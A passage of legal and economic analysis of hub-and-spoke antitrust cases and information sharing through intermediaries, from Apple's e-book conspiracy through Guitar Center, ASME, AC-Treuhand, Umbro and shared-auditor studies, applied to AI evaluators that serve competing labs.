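Suppose a new novel has a hardcover list price of $26, and Amazon pays the publisher $13 for each e-book. Apple caps the e-book's price at $12.99, and the publisher keeps 70% of the price when a retailer sells the e-book as its agent. The table follows an example in Cote's opinion and assumes that Amazon would also take 30% if it became an agent.

| Publisher's decision | Price to readers | Publisher's income per Amazon sale | Publisher's income per Apple sale |
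|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Apple's contract | $9.99 | $13.00 | none |
| Sign, and leave Amazon on wholesale terms | $9.99 in both shops | $13.00 | $6.99 |
| Sign, and move Amazon to agency | $12.99 in both shops | $9.09 | $9.09 |

If the publisher sells 100 copies, 20 of them through Apple, it earns about $1,180 by signing and leaving Amazon alone. That is $120 less than the $1,300 it would have earned by selling all 100 through Amazon, and readers still pay $9.99 everywhere. Without the clause, the publisher could have charged $12.99 in Apple's shop and avoided a fight with Amazon. The clause made that compromise pointless, so a publisher that signed had good reason to confront Amazon. Cue later told colleagues that "any decent MFN forces the model".

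Moving Amazon to agency looks even worse at first, since 100 copies then bring in only $909. But the publishers were also considering what Amazon would pay them later. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, warned the parent company of HarperCollins that Amazon would soon pay publishers only 70% of $9.99, or $6.99 a copy. If he was right, publishers were better off receiving $9.09 a copy under agency, and higher e-book prices would also protect hardcovers.

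A publisher could hardly raise its e-book prices by itself. Amazon could stop selling the publisher's books, and even if Amazon gave in, the publisher's $12.99 novels would have to compete with other publishers' novels at $9.99. Amazon's Kindle vice-president, Russell Grandinetti, testified that if Macmillan alone had demanded agency terms, Amazon would not have negotiated them. Each publisher therefore wanted its competitors to sign with Apple and make the same demand of Amazon. Like the bicycle shops that could manage without the brand, each publisher would lose by signing alone but hoped to gain if all of them signed.

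The clause alone did not produce an agreement, however. Apple offered the same contract to Random House, the largest of the six publishers, which refused because it thought it would do better on wholesale terms. The five that signed wanted to know that others would sign too.

### What Apple told each publisher

At the December meetings, Cue told every publisher that Apple would open the shop only if all the major publishers joined. His January emails to them were almost identical, and some began "After talking to all the other publishers". When he sent the draft contracts, Apple assured each publisher that everyone was getting the same terms. His colleague Keith Moerer also sent each one a table of bestsellers from all six companies, laid out to show that Apple was treating them alike.

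Apple's assurances became more specific as the launch approached. On 21 January, Cue wrote to Macmillan and Penguin that one publisher had completed its agreement and two more were very close. Penguin wanted assurance that three others would sign, and Cue gave it. HarperCollins held out longest because it disliked the caps and the commission. Cue suggested that Jobs call James Murdoch at HarperCollins's parent company and reassure him that three publishers had already signed, so joining them would take no "leap of faith". By the next day, Jobs had told Murdoch that Apple had four publishers.

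Macmillan nearly dropped out. On 20 January, Sargent told Amazon that it could choose between wholesale and agency terms. Over dinner that night, Cue explained to him that any publisher signing with Apple would have to move Amazon to agency. Sargent wrote the next day that he might refuse. Cue then phoned Carolyn Reidy of Simon & Schuster and Brian Murray of HarperCollins, and urged Sargent to talk to them. Sargent spoke to Murray for eight minutes and Reidy for fifteen, then immediately called Amazon to say that it could have only agency terms.

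This evidence goes further than that in *Toys "R" Us*, where Goddu mostly carried the messages himself, because Cue sent a hesitant supplier to be persuaded by its competitors. The publishers' chief executives also kept in touch without his help, phoning each other more than 100 times between 8 December and 26 January. At trial, Cue said he had wanted to assure the publishers "that they weren't going to be alone", because they were all afraid of Amazon.

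### Amazon gives way

On 28 January, the day after the iPad's launch, Sargent flew to Seattle and told Amazon it could either accept agency terms or wait seven months for the e-book of each new Macmillan release. Amazon responded by removing the buy buttons for Macmillan's print and Kindle books. But the other four publishers were making similar demands, and within three days Amazon announced that it would give in. It also complained to the FTC in writing that the publishers had all made their demands at once.

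Apple monitored whether the publishers reached agreements with Amazon. In April, Cue cut the price of some Penguin titles in Apple's shop to $9.99, telling Jobs that Penguin "didn't get their Amazon deal done". Penguin did not reach an agreement with Amazon until June. The most-favoured-nation clause therefore also helped to enforce the plan, since a publisher without an Amazon agreement lost its higher prices at Apple until it reached one.

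In the first five months, the publishers set more than 96% of their bestseller prices, at both shops, within 1% of Apple's caps. Within about two weeks of the change, their average prices at Amazon rose by 14.2% for new releases, 42.7% for bestsellers and 18.6% overall. The Second Circuit also cited a rise of 23.9% overall for the full year to February 2011, including a rise of 27.5% for books that were neither new releases nor bestsellers. The publishers had raised the prices of those books partly to make up for what they were losing under the new contracts.

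Random House is a useful comparison because it stayed on wholesale terms for another year. Its average price barely moved from about $8. One expert estimated that the other five publishers sold 14.5% fewer e-books than they would have if their sales had followed Random House's. Apple replied that Amazon had been promoting Random House titles, which could explain some of the gap. But when Random House switched to agency in early 2011, its prices rose by 18.3% and its unit sales fell by 16.7%, so promotion can hardly be the main explanation. Apple also noted that average e-book prices across the market fell over the next two years. Prices had already been falling before Apple arrived, as lower-priced publishers and older titles entered the market. Cote gave Apple's evidence little weight because its experts had not accounted for such changes.

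### The remedy

All five publishers settled before trial and agreed that for a period they would not restrict retailers' e-book pricing. Cote ordered Apple not to sign contracts with those publishers that limited Apple's freedom to cut prices, and to treat other companies' e-book apps like any other apps on its devices. She also appointed an outside monitor to check Apple's compliance. Apple tried to have the monitor disqualified and lost, according to Justia's summary of that appeal, *United States v. Apple Inc., No. 14-60 (2d Cir. 2015)* (2015).

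Cote wrote that agency contracts, price caps, most-favoured-nation clauses and simultaneous negotiations with competing suppliers were not wrongful in themselves, but that Apple had broken the law by using them to help a conspiracy.

In a separate settlement in 2014, Apple agreed that if it lost its appeal, it would pay $450 million, mostly to e-book buyers, to resolve the buyers' and states' claims. After losing the appeal, Apple asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The U.S. Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The Court refused to hear the case in March 2016, and Apple had to pay.

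### Should the per se rule apply to the hub?

Apple argued that even if the publishers had fixed prices among themselves, a court should judge Apple under the rule of reason, because it was a retailer and its only contracts were vertical. It also said that the classic hub-and-spoke cases involved dominant firms, while Apple had not yet sold any e-books. Cote rejected both arguments because Apple had taken part directly in a horizontal agreement and no court had held that a hub must be dominant.

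On appeal, the three judges split three ways. Judge Debra Ann Livingston, who wrote the main opinion, held that a court should look at the restraint the parties agreed on rather than each party's place in the supply chain. Here, competing publishers had agreed to raise prices. Apple had organised and joined that agreement, so the per se rule applied to Apple as well as to the publishers. Livingston saw no reason to believe that a cartel's organiser does less harm than its members.

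Judge Raymond Lohier agreed, which gave the per se ruling a majority. But he did not join the part of the opinion in which Livingston explained why Apple would also have lost under the rule of reason, so that part had only her vote.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He accepted that Apple had deliberately organised a conspiracy among the publishers, but thought the rule of reason should apply to a vertical firm's part in it. He relied on *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), in which the Supreme Court said that a vertical price agreement that helps a cartel would have to be held unlawful under the rule of reason. Livingston replied that this passage is about vertical contracts, whereas the government had challenged the horizontal agreement that Apple used its contracts to bring about.

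Jacobs dissented and would have ruled for Apple under the rule of reason. He thought Amazon's pricing kept other shops out of the market and the publishers' joint action removed that barrier. He pointed out that Amazon's share had since fallen from 90% to 60%. Livingston called this theory "marketplace vigilantism". She noted that Barnes & Noble had launched its own e-reader without any conspiracy two months before Apple's announcement, and that Google had been planning to sell e-books at wholesale.

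Jacobs was right that e-book retailing became less concentrated after 2010, but readers paid more at all the major retailers because the publishers had stopped them from competing on price. His reading of *Leegin* would also produce an odd result, because five publishers would be automatically liable while the company that brought them together could argue that the arrangement did more good than harm. The majority's view is more convincing, though it is harsh on a hub with good motives, such as an evaluator that arranged a pause among labs for safety.

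### Guitar Center and the trade association

The guitar case also involved a powerful retailer and several suppliers that adopted similar terms. Guitar Center, the largest seller of musical instruments in the United States, had nearly a third of retail sales by the plaintiffs' account. Five manufacturers (Fender, Gibson, Yamaha, Hoshino and Kaman) adopted minimum-advertised-price policies after Guitar Center pressed them to. These policies set the lowest price at which any shop could advertise the manufacturers' instruments.

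The makers and Guitar Center belonged to the same trade association, the National Association of Music Merchants. The FTC alleged that between 2005 and 2007 the association ran meetings where competing retailers discussed these policies, suitable retail prices and the need to raise them. The association settled without admitting anything or paying a fine, and promised to stop helping its members exchange such information. Guitar buyers then sued the association, Guitar Center and the makers.

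The buyers did not challenge Guitar Center's vertical agreements with the makers, so their claim depended entirely on a rim. The trial judge dismissed it under *Twombly* because the complaint did not make such an agreement plausible. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Carlos Bea, in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), wrote that a hub-and-spoke conspiracy is simply a collection of vertical and horizontal agreements. A court should take it apart, judge the vertical agreements under the rule of reason and treat the horizontal ones as illegal per se. (He could find no place on the wheel for a trade association, and suggested "lug nuts".)

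### Six plus factors that failed

The buyers had no direct evidence that the makers had agreed with each other, so they offered six plus factors. The most important was that each maker had acted against its own interest. Bea agreed that this could be powerful evidence if no reasonable maker would have adopted such a policy without assurances that the others would too. But the buyers had alleged in their own complaint that the makers gave in to Guitar Center's pressure in exchange for large orders, which gave each maker a sufficient reason to comply, whatever its competitors did.

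The buyers also said that the makers had acted simultaneously, but by the buyers' own account the makers had adopted the policies over several years. Bea added that even faster adoption would have been little evidence of a conspiracy, because all five makers were responding to the same big customer.

Every firm that would like to charge more has a motive to conspire. If a common motive were strong evidence of conspiracy, almost any concentrated industry would look like one.

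Two of the factors concerned the trade association. Bea held that going to meetings where people exchange information and recommend strategies does not suggest an illegal agreement, since trade associations do these things for lawful reasons too. He also gave no weight to the FTC's investigation of the association, because the FTC had relied on its own statute, which does not require proof of an agreement, and had never alleged that the makers agreed to adopt the policies.

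The last factor was rising prices. In 2006, the number of guitars sold fell by 9.6% while the average price rose by 6.1%. These figures covered all guitars, including cheap imports, so the defendants' own prices might have fallen. Costs could also have gone up, which would be expected to raise prices and lower sales without any conspiracy.

Judge Harry Pregerson dissented, arguing that the majority should have weighed the six factors together instead of one at a time. He also thought it unfair to fault the buyers for being vague about the terms and dates of the policies. The trial judge had let them ask who attended the association's meetings and what was said there, but not what the policies contained. According to *Law Profs Say 9th Circ. Wrongly Tossed Guitar Antitrust Row* (Gurrieri, 2015), three law professors urged the court to reconsider, arguing that it had misapplied the Supreme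 Court's test.

Pregerson's objection about the evidence is partly persuasive, because the policies were confidential and the buyers could not easily describe documents they had not seen. But seeing the policies might not have helped them much, because they needed evidence of what the makers had told each other, or what Guitar Center had told each maker about the others. His argument about prices is weaker. He treated falling sales as proof of falling demand, when higher prices alone could have reduced sales.

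Bea's opinion binds federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters. A Californian judge may find the Second Circuit's opinion persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Bea never had to decide which rule applies to a hub that has organised a rim, so a Californian court might still have to choose between Livingston's view and Jacobs's. The Ninth Circuit has remained sceptical, and in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) it rejected an antitrust claim about Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software.

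### Pressure and assurance

The law firm Winston & Strawn told its clients in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Alleged Hub-and-Spoke MAP Conspiracy* (2015) that some might see a conflict between the two appeals courts. Livingston took shared motive and price rises seriously as evidence, while Bea dismissed both. But Livingston had a full trial record in which those facts fitted with emails, phone records and testimony, whereas Bea had only a complaint. Both courts required an agreement among the competitors, and neither would have inferred one from similar contracts alone.

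Guitar Center gave each maker a reason to comply that did not depend on the other makers. A guitar company that wanted the retailer's orders could adopt the policy in 2005 whether or not a competitor followed in 2007. Apple could not offer the publishers a similar independent reason to sign. The publishers expected to earn less on every e-book, and the benefit they hoped for would come only if enough of them moved together, so they asked who else was signing, and Apple told them. The timing is consistent with this difference, since the publishers all signed within three days while the makers took about three years.

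Bea's reasoning about assurances would have favoured the buyers if Fender had told Guitar Center that it would adopt a policy only if Gibson did, and Guitar Center had reported back that Gibson had agreed. In the Apple case, the five publishers' signatures would have been much weaker evidence of a rim if Apple had paid each publisher a large advance to sign and told it nothing about the others.

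## Testing bodies, consultants, auditors and banks that served rivals, 1961 to 2016

O'Donnell, Toys "R" Us and Apple were all in the trade they affected. An AI evaluator is more like a testing laboratory, standards committee, consultancy or auditor, which serves competing firms but doesn't sell what they sell. Such bodies have also faced antitrust claims. In the American cases below, plaintiffs alleged that established firms had used a testing or standards body against a newcomer. In the main European case, a consultancy had helped its clients run cartels. The best evidence on whether shared advisers leak secrets comes from finance and accounting research.

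### A seal of approval for gas burners

Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas distributors, pipeline companies and burner makers, tested burners in its own laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but never got the seal. It sued the association and ten members, alleging that the tests followed no objective standard and that competing manufacturers influenced the results. Radiant said its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed.

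According to the complaint, two gas distributors refused to supply gas for burners that the association had not approved, which would leave buyers unable to use them. Without that refusal, Radiant might have lost only a few cautious customers for lack of a seal.

The lower courts dismissed the case. The appeals court saw no harm to the public, because Radiant had not shown that fewer burners were being sold overall or that buyers had lost a superior product. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961). It relied on *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), in which a small appliance shop complained that manufacturers had agreed with a larger competitor not to supply it. Under *Klor's*, a group boycott can violate Section 1 even if the victim is so small that its absence barely affects the market.

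Because the case had not gone to trial, the Court had to assume that Radiant's allegations were true, and it never decided whether anyone had rigged the tests. Its reasoning also depended on the refusal to supply gas. A laboratory that fails a product and publishes the result has not stopped anyone from buying it. The Court later narrowed the rule on boycotts in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), where it required evidence that a group had market power or controlled something competitors needed before applying the per se rule to the group's expulsion of a member.

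### The boiler committee's letter

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that had more than 90,000 members by the early 1980s. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the work on its roughly 400 technical codes. The codes were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted the boiler code, and a product that did not meet it was hard to sell.

The boiler code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low, since a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel introduced one with a short time delay, so that surging and bubbling water would not shut the boiler down unnecessarily. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

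John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code, and James and Hardin helped to word the question so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter. ASME's staff forwarded all such inquiries to the subcommittee chairman, so Hardin wrote the reply. Because he treated it as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery on 29 April 1971.

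Hardin wrote that a device with a time delay could not assure that the water would stay above the danger point. This was wrong, because a manufacturer could mount the device higher to leave room for the delay. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used his statement to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time ASME considered the complaint, James was chairman of the subcommittee. In June 1972, ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering James's part in the original inquiry. His part became public in 1975, when he testified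 to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The judge ordered it to pay about $7.5 million, but an appeals court found the amount too high and sent it back for recalculation.

### Why the nonprofit was liable

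In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld the finding against ASME by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five of the six, relied on the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes an organisation responsible for what its agent does while appearing to outsiders to act for it, even if the agent is secretly working for someone else. Hardin's letter had damaged Hydrolevel because readers took it as ASME's opinion.

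ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved Hardin's conduct or if he had meant to benefit ASME. Blackmun thought that requiring approval would reward an organisation for knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. He considered Hardin's intent irrelevant, because the harm to competition is the same whoever the agent hopes to benefit. ASME's nonprofit status did not matter either, because it earned fees, prestige and influence from its codes, and nobody else could supervise the people who interpreted them.

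Blackmun also cited a 1973 McDonnell & Miller memo that recommended keeping James on the staff. The memo credited the company's success largely to his skill in getting code-making bodies "to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and described this as a planned strategy. McDonnell & Miller had over 70% of the market.

Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented with two others, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One dishonest answer had exposed it to damages that could destroy many nonprofits, while the companies that gained from the fraud had settled for $800,000. He also doubted that ASME could do much to prevent such frauds. Powell was right that the result was disproportionate, but he was probably wrong about prevention. After the lawsuit, ASME began publishing its replies to technical inquiries so that engineers could check them, which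 led to a few corrections.

Writing for the US Supreme Court, Justice Blackmun noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations. An evaluator that honestly but wrongly reports that a model is dangerous would therefore be in a much better position than ASME. Its greater risk would be an employee who slants a report to help one lab and publishes it under the evaluator's name.

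It is less clear that the ruling would make an evaluator liable for a leak. Hardin needed ASME's stationery to do damage, whereas an employee who tells a friend about a rival's next model is not relying on the employer's reputation. The friend's lab might still believe the tip because of where the employee works, but that is a weaker argument for liability.

### A consultancy in other people's cartels

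AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, managed trade associations, compiled market statistics and audited the figures that companies reported. Much of this work is ordinary, but from December 1993 until 2000 the firm also served two European cartels in plastic additives called heat stabilisers, one for tin stabilisers and one for products based on soybean oil. Both cartels fixed prices, set sales quotas, divided up customers and exchanged sensitive information.

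AC-Treuhand organised meetings for the producers and took an active part in them. It collected the producers' sales data and shared it with them, which let them check whether everyone was keeping to the quotas. It also offered to mediate when they quarrelled and encouraged them to compromise. Goddu had done something similar for the toy makers to protect his shops, whereas AC-Treuhand did it for a fee. In 2009, the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each cartel.

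The consultancy appealed, arguing that the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only to firms that restrict their own conduct in a market. It sold no stabilisers and had no plans to, so it argued that it had given up no freedom to compete. Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl Issues Opinion on Liability of Cartel Facilitators* reports that Nils Wahl, one of the court's advisers, agreed. He recommended overturning the decision because a consultancy outside the cartel's market and its neighbouring markets could not be liable for helping the cartel.

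In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Wahl's advice. It found nothing in the treaty that limits the ban to firms active in the affected market, and thought such a limit would make the ban much less effective. The Commission had to prove that the firm intended its own conduct to contribute to the cartel's aims, and that it either knew what the other members were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. AC-Treuhand easily met both conditions because it had signed its contracts with the producers specifically to help them fix prices and divide the market.

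AC-Treuhand also complained that it could not have predicted this, because no EU court had ruled on a firm like it when it did the work. The judges replied that professional advisers should take legal advice about risky work, and that the Commission had already condemned a consultancy in 1980 for helping a cartel of Italian glass makers. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) described the judgment as the court's first on facilitating cartels.

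The complaint about unpredictability deserves some sympathy in principle, because one Commission decision from 1980 gave little warning. But AC-Treuhand is unlikely to have been surprised. Wolters Kluwer's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* points out that AC-Treuhand or its predecessor, Fides Trust, had acted as a facilitator in numerous cases. In 2003, the Commission had given it only a symbolic fine for similar work in another chemical industry, because holding a consultancy liable was still fairly new.

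The firm also wanted the Commission to base its fines on the fees it had earned. The Court of Justice of the European Union refused, reasoning that an adviser's fees show what it gained from a cartel but not how much the cartel mattered or how much the adviser contributed to it. The Commission could therefore choose a lump sum. EU fines are capped at 10% of a firm's turnover, however, so a small consultancy faces nothing like the joint liability for treble damages that an American hub does. (Victims in Europe can sue for compensation separately.)

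A consultancy does not join a cartel merely by compiling statistics for competitors. AC-Treuhand's statistics mattered because it knew about the quotas and was helping to enforce them. The American cases against RealPage and Agri Stats, which pooled data from competing landlords and meat producers, are harder because they depend largely on what the data allowed those landlords and producers to do.

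### What a supplier may pass between retailers

European law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses the same concept, and British judges had to decide when a retailer becomes responsible for information that its supplier passes to a competitor.

One of the cases was about England football shirts made by Umbro. JJB Sports was the country's largest sports retailer, with 430 shops. An adult shirt usually cost £39.99. In 1999 a discounter called Sports Soccer started selling replica shirts for less, and JJB responded with a price war, which it ended in April 2000. Sports Soccer kept discounting and charged £32 to £34 for the England shirt just before the European Championship, when sales would be highest.

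JJB complained to Umbro repeatedly. An Umbro executive testified that JJB's bosses used phrases such as "this is getting out of hand, sort it". Umbro had a strong reason to respond, because JJB spent £10.3 million on Umbro replica kit in 2000 and another £20.5 million on other Umbro clothing, which it could have bought from Nike instead. But Sports Soccer would raise its price only if it knew that the other big retailers would not undercut it. JJB told Umbro that it would not discount, and Umbro gave Sports Soccer the assurance it wanted. Umbro also threatened to cut Sports Soccer's supplies. Sports Soccer raised its price on 3 June and kept it there until 21 June, by which time England were out of the tournament.

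JJB admitted that it had an unlawful vertical agreement with Umbro but denied any arrangement with Sports Soccer. The Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled against it. In the Tribunal's view, a retailer joins a concerted practice if it tells a supplier its future prices, it is reasonably foreseeable that the supplier might use the information to influence the market, and the supplier then passes it to another retailer.

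JJB's lawyers objected that this was too broad, since retailers often discuss their plans with suppliers. In *Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd v OFT* (2006), the Court of Appeal agreed that the Tribunal might have gone too far. The court set out a narrower test with three steps, in which A is the first retailer, B is the supplier and C is the second retailer.

| Step in the test | The England shirt | An example that would fail |
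|---|---|---|
| A tells B its future prices, and the circumstances suggest that A intends B to influence the market by passing them on | JJB complained about discounting and told Umbro that it would not discount | A shop tells its supplier about a planned sale so that the supplier can deliver enough stock |
| B tells C, who can be taken to know why A disclosed the information | Umbro assured Sports Soccer that the other big retailers would not discount | A salesman lets the price slip, and C thinks he is gossiping |
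| C uses the information in setting its own prices | Sports Soccer raised its price | C has already printed its catalogue and changes nothing |

If all three steps are present, A, B and C are all parties to the concerted practice. The case is even stronger if C sends its own intentions back to A in the same way. The regulator doesn't have to prove that A and C promised each other anything. It also doesn't have to prove that customers paid more, because the judges treated this kind of exchange as having the object of restricting competition.

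The change from foreseeability to intention matters most when the middleman is careless. Under the Tribunal's wording, a shop with a good reason to tell its supplier about a sale might still be liable because it should have guessed that the supplier's salesman would pass the news on. Under the Court of Appeal's test, it would not be liable, though a court can infer intention from the circumstances and need not believe a retailer's denial. JJB still lost because it had little reason to tell Umbro its plans during a campaign against discounting unless it wanted Umbro to use them.

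The same judgment covered a case about toys in which Hasbro was the middleman, whereas in the United States it had been one of the spokes. The Office of Fair Trading found in *Agreements between Hasbro U.K. Ltd, Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd* (2003) that Hasbro and the two retailers had fixed the prices of some Hasbro toys and games. Argos and Littlewoods appealed and lost. Hasbro had cooperated under a leniency agreement and paid no fine, although the information had passed through it.

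An American court would probably have found a rim in the football case because of the assurances. The British test can also apply where the evidence of a common plan is weaker, because it depends on what each firm knew and intended when the information was passed on. But the test was written for prices, so a regulator would have to show that sharing a lab's release date or test results reduces uncertainty between competitors in a similar way.

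### Companies that avoid a rival's bank or auditor

In all these cases, somebody wanted the middleman to act as it did. The studies of banks and auditors deal instead with the danger that an adviser passes a client's secrets to a competitor against the client's wishes.

An investment bank that sells a company's shares or bonds learns a great deal about the company's plans. In *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (2010), Asker and Ljungqvist found that large American companies tended not to share a bank with others in their industry, but only where the companies competed closely enough to react to each other's decisions. This pattern alone might only reflect old habits, or banks that preferred to have one large client in each industry. Asker and Ljungqvist therefore used bank mergers as a test, because a merger could leave two rivals with the same bank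 when neither had chosen to share one.

Aobdia (2015) asked a similar question about auditors in *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice*. Using data on US public companies, he found that competitors were less likely to share an auditor when they had more to lose from a leak. This is perhaps more surprising than the result for banks, because companies often want an auditor who knows their industry well, and auditors learn an industry by working for several companies in it.

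Neither result shows that a bank or auditor leaked anything. Suppose an industry has five equally popular banks. Two companies choosing at random would share a bank 20% of the time. If close competitors share one only 12% of the time, the gap of eight percentage points measures how much they avoid each other's banks. The gap depends on what the companies believe, so it would be the same size whether banks leaked constantly or had never leaked. Companies might also avoid a rival's bank for other reasons, such as a worry that it will give its best people to the bigger client.

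When companies avoid advisers who serve their rivals, leaks also become harder to study. Companies with the most valuable secrets are the least likely to share an adviser with a rival, so those that do share one mostly have little to lose from a leak. Finding no leaks among them would not show that sharing is safe for other companies. Frontier labs have so few evaluators to choose from that they cannot easily avoid sharing one with a rival, so they rely on contracts and on firewalls like METR's.

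### Shared auditors in takeovers

Evidence from takeovers comes closer to showing that information moves between an auditor's clients. A buyer wants to know the lowest price the target's owners would accept, and the target's auditor knows the target's finances in detail. If the buyer uses the same auditor, some of that knowledge might reach the buyer.

Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues tested this in *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016). They compared takeovers of US public companies in which the buyer and target had the same auditor before the deal with those in which they had different auditors. Nearly a quarter of the deals involved a shared auditor. In those deals, buyers paid a smaller premium over the target's market price. When the deal was announced, the target's shares rose less than in other deals, while the buyer's shares did better. The pattern was stronger when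 the same local office had audited both companies, as one would expect if individual auditors were talking to each other.

This is better evidence of a leak than avoidance is, because the buyer appears to have gained at the target's expense. If a shared auditor had only given the buyer more confidence in the target's accounts, the buyer should have been willing to pay more, not less. But the study did not observe an auditor passing on a secret, and companies do not choose their takeover targets at random. Two clients of one local office are usually neighbours. Their directors may know each other, and a friendly deal with no rival bidder tends to be cheaper. The study controlled for many features of the deals, but it could not control for informal contact between directors.

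Even if auditors helped the buyers, the result is only partly relevant to competition. Many buyers and targets are not competitors, and a buyer that learns a secret in a takeover gains by paying the target's shareholders less. None of the three studies measured whether a competitor used a secret to compete less hard for customers.

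## Companies that pool rivals' confidential data, 1969 to 2026

The oil companies, meat processors and landlords in the following cases gave a middleman their confidential data in exchange for information about their competitors, whereas companies that avoid a rival's bank or auditor are trying to keep their data from competitors. An exchange like this can violate Section 1 even if nobody agrees on a price. In two recent cases, the government sued the middleman.

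### Boxes, plasterboard and salaries

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court held that eighteen makers of cardboard boxes had violated Section 1 by exchanging price information, because the exchange had stabilised prices. Together they shipped about 90% of the boxes in the southeastern United States. A company would phone a competitor to ask what it had last charged a customer, and the competitor usually answered because it expected the same favour in return. A company that learned a rival's price usually matched it. None of them had promised to charge a particular price, but their understanding that whoever asked would later answer was the agreement that Section 1 requires.

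Three justices dissented, and the evidence of harm was fairly weak. The number of box factories in the region had doubled over the period and prices had been drifting down, both of which would be surprising if competition had stopped.

The decision also left lower courts unsure whether such exchanges were illegal per se. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Citizens & Southern National Bank* (1975) that they were not, and explained why in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. Sharing information can make a market more competitive. For example, a factory that learns that it spends far more on power than others can try to fix the problem. Judges should therefore apply the rule of reason, and look mainly at the industry's structure and the kind of information the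 companies exchange.

The box and plasterboard makers had talked to each other directly, but the Second Circuit's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001) dealt with an exchange through a consultancy. Roberta Todd sued Exxon and 13 other oil and petrochemical companies, which together employed 80% to 90% of the industry's workforce. She alleged that they had held down the pay of managers, professionals and technical staff by sharing salary information.

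Pay is hard to compare across companies because their jobs differ, so the companies used certain jobs at Chevron as benchmarks. Chevron and Unocal each met with half of the other companies to decide which of their jobs matched the benchmarks. The consultancy Towers Perrin then compiled and refined the figures and sent them back on paper and diskettes. A second survey covered 30 job families and was updated several times a year. A company could get figures from as few as three companies, and Exxon allegedly used these subsets to compare itself with six specific rivals. Personnel staff also met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. The updated surveys let each company check whether the others had followed their announced budgets.

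Todd alleged that Exxon's salaries fell by 4.1% relative to the six rivals' salaries between 1987 and 1994. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because Todd had not alleged facts to support an agreement on pay. Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, reinstated it. She explained that an exchange of information can serve as a plus factor in a price-fixing case, but a plaintiff can also challenge the exchange itself, as Todd had done.

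Sotomayor's ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find that anyone had broken the law. She judged the complaint by a standard more generous to plaintiffs than the one the Supreme Court adopted six years later in *Twombly*. Todd had not sued the middleman, Towers Perrin. In 2023, the Justice Department sued only the middleman, Agri Stats, and not the companies that subscribed to it.

### Why shared data weakens competition

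A price cut wins customers only until competitors match it. A cut that they take six months to notice may pay for itself, but one they learn of within a week probably won't, so the company may decide not to make it. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the government's settlement with Agri Stats, calls this "softening competition" and points out that it can happen without any collusion. Shared data also helps companies that are already colluding to catch cheats, and it can make a future cartel easier to organise.

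The danger depends partly on the data's subject, age and level of detail. Prices, output and costs are especially sensitive because they reveal a competitor's choices or help to predict them. Older figures tend to be less sensitive because they describe choices that a rival may since have changed, but no particular age makes data harmless. The Department of Justice notes that information several months old can still be current if companies renew their contracts only once a year. Figures for one company or factory reveal more than an average does, though an average can still reveal a good deal if few companies contribute to it.

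Courts also ask who else can see the data. Exxon and the other companies kept the salary survey results to themselves. PLANSPONSOR's *Salary Data Practices Fuel Antitrust Lawsuit* reported that Sotomayor thought sharing them with employees might have reduced the harm, since employees could have used them to ask for a raise or look for a better-paying employer.

An exchange is also more dangerous when a few companies make most of the sales and customers see their products as interchangeable. The total number of companies doesn't have to be tiny, since there were 18 in the box case and 14 in Todd's.

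The Department also counts it against an information exchange if the data is reliable. Competitors may lie to each other, so they act more confidently on data that a trusted third party has audited. This is awkward for AI evaluators, whose results are valuable because they are independent. The Department is concerned, too, that exchanges can discourage innovation. Copying a competitor's efficient methods helps companies that lag behind, but if everyone can copy quickly, companies have little reason to pay for the next improvement. An AI lab would face the same problem if it expected its training methods to reach its rivals within weeks.

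### Agri Stats and the meat processors

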